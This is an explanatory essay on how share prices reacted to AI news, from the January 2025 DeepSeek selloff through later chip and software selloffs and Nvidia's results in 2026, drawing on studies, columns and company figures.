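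### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

The standard explanation for the selloff is that DeepSeek had shown how to build good models with fewer chips. If other developers could do the same, they would need fewer GPUs, fewer data centres and less electricity. The losses fit this explanation well, because the companies that fell furthest sold those things.

Yue Zhao of Singapore Management University tested the pattern across American companies in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025). Zhao used an event study, which estimates how much each share would normally have moved, given the wider market, and attributes any difference from its actual move to the news. The study covered the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. Zhao classed a company as exposed to generative AI if its managers had mentioned the subject in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024.

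AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on this measure. Among the other companies, those exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those that were not. This gain was worth about $200 billion across 733 companies, and it did not reverse over the following month. So investors expected cheap AI to help its users, as Axios had argued, but the users' gain was about a third of what Nvidia alone lost on the Monday.

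Zhao labelled the paper preliminary, and its window also includes the Stargate rally and Tuesday's rebound. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, compared closing prices on 24 and 27 January, which isolates the selloff but does not adjust for other news. World semiconductor shares fell 12.0%, while world shares as a whole fell 0.9%. Taboga warned against reading these figures as the effect of R1, because companies were also reporting results.

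Many people thought the investors who sold had drawn the wrong conclusion. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, expected cheaper models to raise total demand for chips, as falling computing costs had done for sixty years. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and it requires use to grow faster than efficiency. If each answer takes a tenth of the computing, people must ask for more than ten times as many answers before chipmakers gain. Reasoning models make it easier for demand to grow that much, since they give better answers when they generate more tokens.

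On the day of the selloff, Axios' *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path* quoted the analyst Gene Munster, who gave a different reason to expect strong demand. He thought the largest buyers wanted the fastest route to human-level AI and would not change their plans for a cheaper one.

Usage did grow enormously. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 7.49 trillion in the same week a year later. That 14-fold growth would outweigh even a tenfold gain in efficiency. OpenRouter may have grown faster than the industry, but Nvidia's sales kept rising too. This is good evidence that the sellers misjudged demand, but it doesn't count against the standard explanation, since investors can sell on a mistaken belief.

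### Why Monday?

Lee also doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and he found it hard to see why investors would have waited a week to react. He suspected that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. Shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12%, and neither company's shares dropped again after the announcement. Lee said he could not prove the theory.

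The other price changes count against the tariff explanation. AMD and Apple also rely on TSMC, but AMD fell much less than Nvidia, and Apple gained over $100 billion in market value. A tariff on Taiwanese chips is also unlikely to have caused an American power company's shares to fall 21%. If traders had already allowed for the tariff, Nvidia should have stayed roughly level on Tuesday, but it rose 8.7%.

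Delayed attention better explains what puzzled both Lee and Axios. The training cost had been public since December, but many investors may not have noticed it or grasped what it meant. Of the 67 analysts covering Nvidia, 61 still rated it a buy on 31 January. The app's rise to the top of Apple's chart brought DeepSeek to wide attention over a single weekend, when American markets were closed.

The delay was also shorter than it seems, because markets were closed on 20 January and only four trading days separated R1's release from the selloff. The Stargate announcement pushed AI shares up during those four days, but Louis-Vincent Gave noted in The Spectator that Nvidia and most other big technology shares had lost those gains by Friday evening. Some investors may therefore have started selling before the weekend.

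Researchers date the news differently. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI (2025)* uses 20 January for R1, while *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure (2026)* lists both that date and 27 January, which it labels "market recognition". *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky (2026)* treats 27 January as the peak of public attention, but it does so partly because the market fell, so it can't show that attention came first. Zhao found that American Google searches for DeepSeek climbed steadily from its release and peaked on 28 January, but the selloff probably caused the last part of that climb. The app's success is better evidence that attention came first, because it came the day before the selloff.

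Emanuel's essay may also have contributed to the selloff. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called it a candidate for the most influential piece of research ever written by someone betting against a share, although Emanuel held no such bet. Emanuel noticed that the essay had more readers in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city, and guessed that Nvidia employees had read it and sold their shares. The guess is weak, because San Jose has many technology workers from other companies. If any Nvidia employees did sell, they would be an exception to Axios's claim that the sellers could only have been professionals.

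## February 2025 to December 2026: later AI selloffs

The January 2025 articles made three claims that can be checked against later events: the AI boom had not ended, competition would reduce Nvidia's margins, and disruption by AI would be "remarkably painless". The first was right about spending and sales. Competition had not visibly reduced Nvidia's margins by late 2026. The third looked right for about a year, until investors in software, memory chips and eventually Nvidia took heavy losses.

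### Nvidia's sales and margins

Nvidia's financial year ended one day before the DeepSeek selloff, so its accounts separate the results from before and after it. The company reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, and almost three times as much for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The forecast for the following quarter comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. The forecast quarter lasts 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so the last column gives gross profit per week.

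| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion | 73.0% | $2.2 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | $3.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | $5.6 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $6.7 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 71–72% | $6.6 billion |

Nvidia's largest customers planned to spend more after the DeepSeek selloff, not less as Axios had predicted. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were due to make over $300 billion of capital spending in 2025, and the day after the selloff Axios was sure that all four were rethinking their plans. A year later they announced $650 billion for 2026, according to *Scare trades and bubble thinking*, by the technology analyst Evans (2026).

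Nvidia's shares also recovered. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by 27 January 2026 they had risen 58% from their price after the selloff, which put them about 31% above their price before it. Nvidia's market capitalisation rose from $2.9 trillion at the close on the day of the selloff to about $4.6 trillion. Nvidia reported that yearly profit rose 65% over roughly the same period, so investors were paying slightly less for each dollar of profit than at the low point. These gains came before the larger swings of autumn 2026.

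Nvidia's gross margin, on a measure that leaves out certain costs, fell from 75.5% to 71.3% in the year to January 2026, but the company reported 75.0% for each of the next two quarters. Competition is unlikely to have caused such a brief dip, because rivals that had won Nvidia's customers or forced down its prices would not normally lose those gains within months.

The forecast of 71–72% may be the start of a more lasting decline. It may also reflect the cost of introducing Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, or the rising price of memory chips. The competition argument gets some support from the sales figures, since Nvidia's data-centre sales to hyperscalers, several of which design their own chips, rose by about 71% in a year, while sales to its other data-centre customers nearly tripled. But Nvidia has not lost its moat if sales to its most dangerous rivals are growing that fast. Axios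 said only that competition would erode the moat "over time", so the prediction could still come true.

### Salmon on AI and investing in 2025

There is little public record of Salmon's own views on AI and share prices after the selloff. His most detailed piece, Axios' *How AI could end the ETF boom* (2025), was about how people invest. Thousands of exchange-traded funds (ETFs) follow narrow themes and charge high fees. One that held cannabis shares charged 1.03% a year. The brokerage Public had just released a tool that turned a written idea into a list of shares, and Salmon expected such tools to replace many specialist funds. He thought the giant index funds were safe because they already charged very little.

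Salmon also found a flaw in the tool's charts of past performance. Its imitation of the S&P 500 appeared to have grown 3,761% in ten years, against 248% for the real index. The tool had applied current weights to the past, so it put 5.5% of the money in Nvidia at the start of the decade, when the company was far smaller. It also left out companies that had since dropped out of the index.

This error can be large. Suppose a company starts at 0.1% of an index and grows 50-fold while everything else doubles. The index gains 105%, and the company then makes up 2.4% of it. A chart that starts with 2.4% in that company shows a gain of 217%. The Daily Upside credited Salmon with the point and quoted Daniel Milks, a financial adviser who had seen clients buy computer-generated strategies without understanding the risks.

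In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, a September 2025 essay for Bloomberg, Salmon (2025) turned to companies that sell computing power. CoreWeave was worth more than $50 billion although its annual losses were approaching $650 million. Oracle's market capitalisation had risen by about $250 billion overnight after it revealed the size of its order book. Salmon found it unclear whether investors were betting on scarcity, with demand exceeding supply for years, or on abundance, with a market worth trillions of dollars. Cheaper AI would hurt companies that profit from scarcity but could help those that rely on abundance.

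In the Slate Money episode *Three-Headed AI Unicorn*, Salmon and his co-hosts discussed Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to help build data centres full of Nvidia chips. Critics of such deals worry that a supplier is funding purchases of its own products.

### Software shares in February 2026

In early February 2026 software shares crashed because investors feared that AI would replace the companies' products. Evans wrote that the selling then spread to other industries, including property services, as investors guessed where the next panic would be. That week, Levine's column *The AI Whateverpocalypse Trade* (2026) offered OpenAI's chief executive a mock business plan, which was to release an AI tool for some line of work and then smirk on television when asked whether it would ruin the existing companies.

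The crash exposed a gap in Axios's argument that whatever hurts the sellers of AI helps the buyers. Software companies buy AI, but so do their competitors, and some of their customers can now write their own programs. A software company with revenue of $100 and costs of $70 makes a profit of $30. If new competition forces it to cut prices by 10% while its costs stay the same, its profit falls by a third, to $20, even if it keeps all its customers.

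Good news about AI's abilities can lower share prices because the more AI can do, the easier it becomes to compete with companies that used to do the same work. Customers may receive most of the benefit through lower prices. Evans noted that investors feared both that AI would not repay the money spent on it and that it would demolish other industries. Those fears are compatible, because a technology can ruin established companies without making its own developers rich.

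Evans thought most of the selling made little sense, and expected more competition between software companies rather than the end of software. He remembered that in the dot-com crash, the same bad story could lower a share price twice, six weeks apart. If that was happening again, some of the February losses came from panic rather than new information.

### Chinese models and chip shares in July 2026

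The closest repeat of the DeepSeek selloff came in July 2026, when investors again worried about competition from cheap, open Chinese models. By 20 July, a fund that holds 30 chip companies had fallen 20% from its record on 22 June, according to an Axios newsletter (2026) written by other journalists after Salmon had left. Intel had lost about 33% and Micron nearly 30%, but Nvidia had lost only about 3%.

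These losses don't fit the theory that cheaper models reduce demand for chips. Nvidia gets about 93% of its revenue from data centres, so a collapse in demand for AI chips should have hurt it badly. In January 2025 Nvidia had indeed fallen much further than AMD.

A better explanation is that the shares that had risen fastest also fell fastest. Even after their losses, Micron was up 169% for the year and Intel 141%. The chip fund was still up 66%, so at its peak it must have more than doubled in under six months. John Roque of 22V Research told Axios that the shares "got to extremes". The Chinese models probably worsened a fall that had already begun. The 20% loss includes a rout on 23 June that had other causes.

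### Paying for the data centres

Investors had doubted the returns on AI spending since at least late 2025, when Oracle's shares plunged after the company reported rising costs, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming* (2025). In March 2026, less than three months before chip shares set their record, an economist interviewed in Rogelberg's *One AI bubble has already burst* (2026) concluded that the previous year's bubble was over.

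The doubts returned in June. On Monday 22 June Alphabet fell 5% and SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, fell 16%. The next day Micron lost more than 13% and the Nasdaq more than 2% (Ruwitch 2026, *Is AI 'one big bubble?'*). Ma (2026), in *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*, traced Tuesday's fall to an announcement by the Korean company SK Hynix that it would slow the growth of its AI memory business. Micron then published strong results, but the selling continued.

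Three companies had also raised about $220 billion from investors. Alphabet had just sold nearly $85 billion of new shares, SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion by listing its shares and $25 billion by selling bonds, and Nvidia had borrowed $25 billion. Investors often sell shares they already own to buy new ones, so prices can fall even if nobody thinks less of AI. JPMorgan's analysts listed the growing supply of shares and possible higher interest rates among the risks to the market.

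In late October, Alphabet lost nearly half a trillion dollars of market value in a week after disappointing results. Rapley (2026) argued in *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* that investors had begun to reward companies whose AI spending produced cash and punish those whose spending did not. Meta and Amazon held up somewhat better that week. Three companies are little evidence for a general rule, but the cash figures give investors a reason to behave that way.

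They watch free cash flow, the cash a company has left after running costs and capital spending. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reported the European Central Bank's finding that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. The bank also cited forecasts that their total capital spending could reach $5.5 trillion by 2030. Salmon had noticed in 2024 that cash was moving from Microsoft to Nvidia, and by 2026 the hyperscalers were borrowing to keep up such payments.

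A company with negative free cash flow can still have plenty of cash. In July, Axios reported that Amazon was on course for negative free cash flow of more than $12 billion in 2026, with over $100 billion still in the bank. The greater danger to chipmakers is that several hyperscalers could cut spending at the same time. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion, more than three years of its direct costs at the October quarter's rate.

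### November 2026

According to Croucher, Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week of 16 to 20 November, although the company had just reported that its revenue had doubled in a year. Several things had gone wrong at once, and only some concerned AI.

Jensen Huang's resignation explains part of Nvidia's loss, since the shares soared when the board reinstated him on Monday 23 November. But it does not explain the fall in other companies' shares. On Friday 13 November, Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up* had already linked a fall in technology shares to the trouble at Nvidia. The S&P 500 lost only 0.4% that day, and six of its 11 sectors rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

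Higher interest rates made AI shares more vulnerable. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was near 5%, about half a percentage point higher than on the day of the DeepSeek selloff, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. In the constant-growth formula, with growth of 6%, raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.5% lowers a company's value by 11%. But yields took almost two years to rise that much, so the increase cannot account for a 23% fall in five days.

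Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares that week in the largest such sale ever. The listing gave investors another large block of AI shares to buy and tested how much they would pay for a company whose value depends almost entirely on future profits. The Associated Press's *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026) reported on Friday that the new shares were falling.

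Croucher's statement that chip companies' results had contained "no nasty surprises" overlooks Nvidia's forecast, which gave investors a business reason to sell that had nothing to do with Huang. Nvidia's weekly gross profit had grown 20% in the October quarter. The next quarter was longer, and the forecast implied no growth in weekly gross profit, because weekly revenue would rise only slightly and the margin would shrink. Companies often forecast cautiously, however, and investors may have expected the lower margin.

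No published figures divide the loss between these causes. The analyst Dan Ives also cited the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and public opposition to data centres, and called the selling "panic driven". Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, reported that the American market's next week was its strongest in more than a year. This quick recovery partly supports Ives's view that panic drove the selling, since AI's prospects are unlikely to have become much worse and then much better within a fortnight.

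For the same reason, a fall in AI shares is weak evidence about what AI can do. A share price also depends on who keeps the profits, how much it costs to borrow and what investors had expected. If AI products did not work, customers would stop paying and the shares would fall, but product tests and sales figures would be more direct evidence of the problem. Croucher cites the telecoms boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. It ended in a wave of bankruptcies that many of the companies building the networks did not survive, but demand eventually caught up and the networks proved useful.

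Investors who held Nvidia shares through the DeepSeek selloff and for the following year had no lasting loss. The June 2026 rout hit South Korea much harder, because Samsung and SK Hynix recently made up nearly half of its main share index. Both fell 12% in a day, enough on their own to take almost 6% off the index. The European Central Bank warned that a debt-financed boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders, even if AI transforms the economy.
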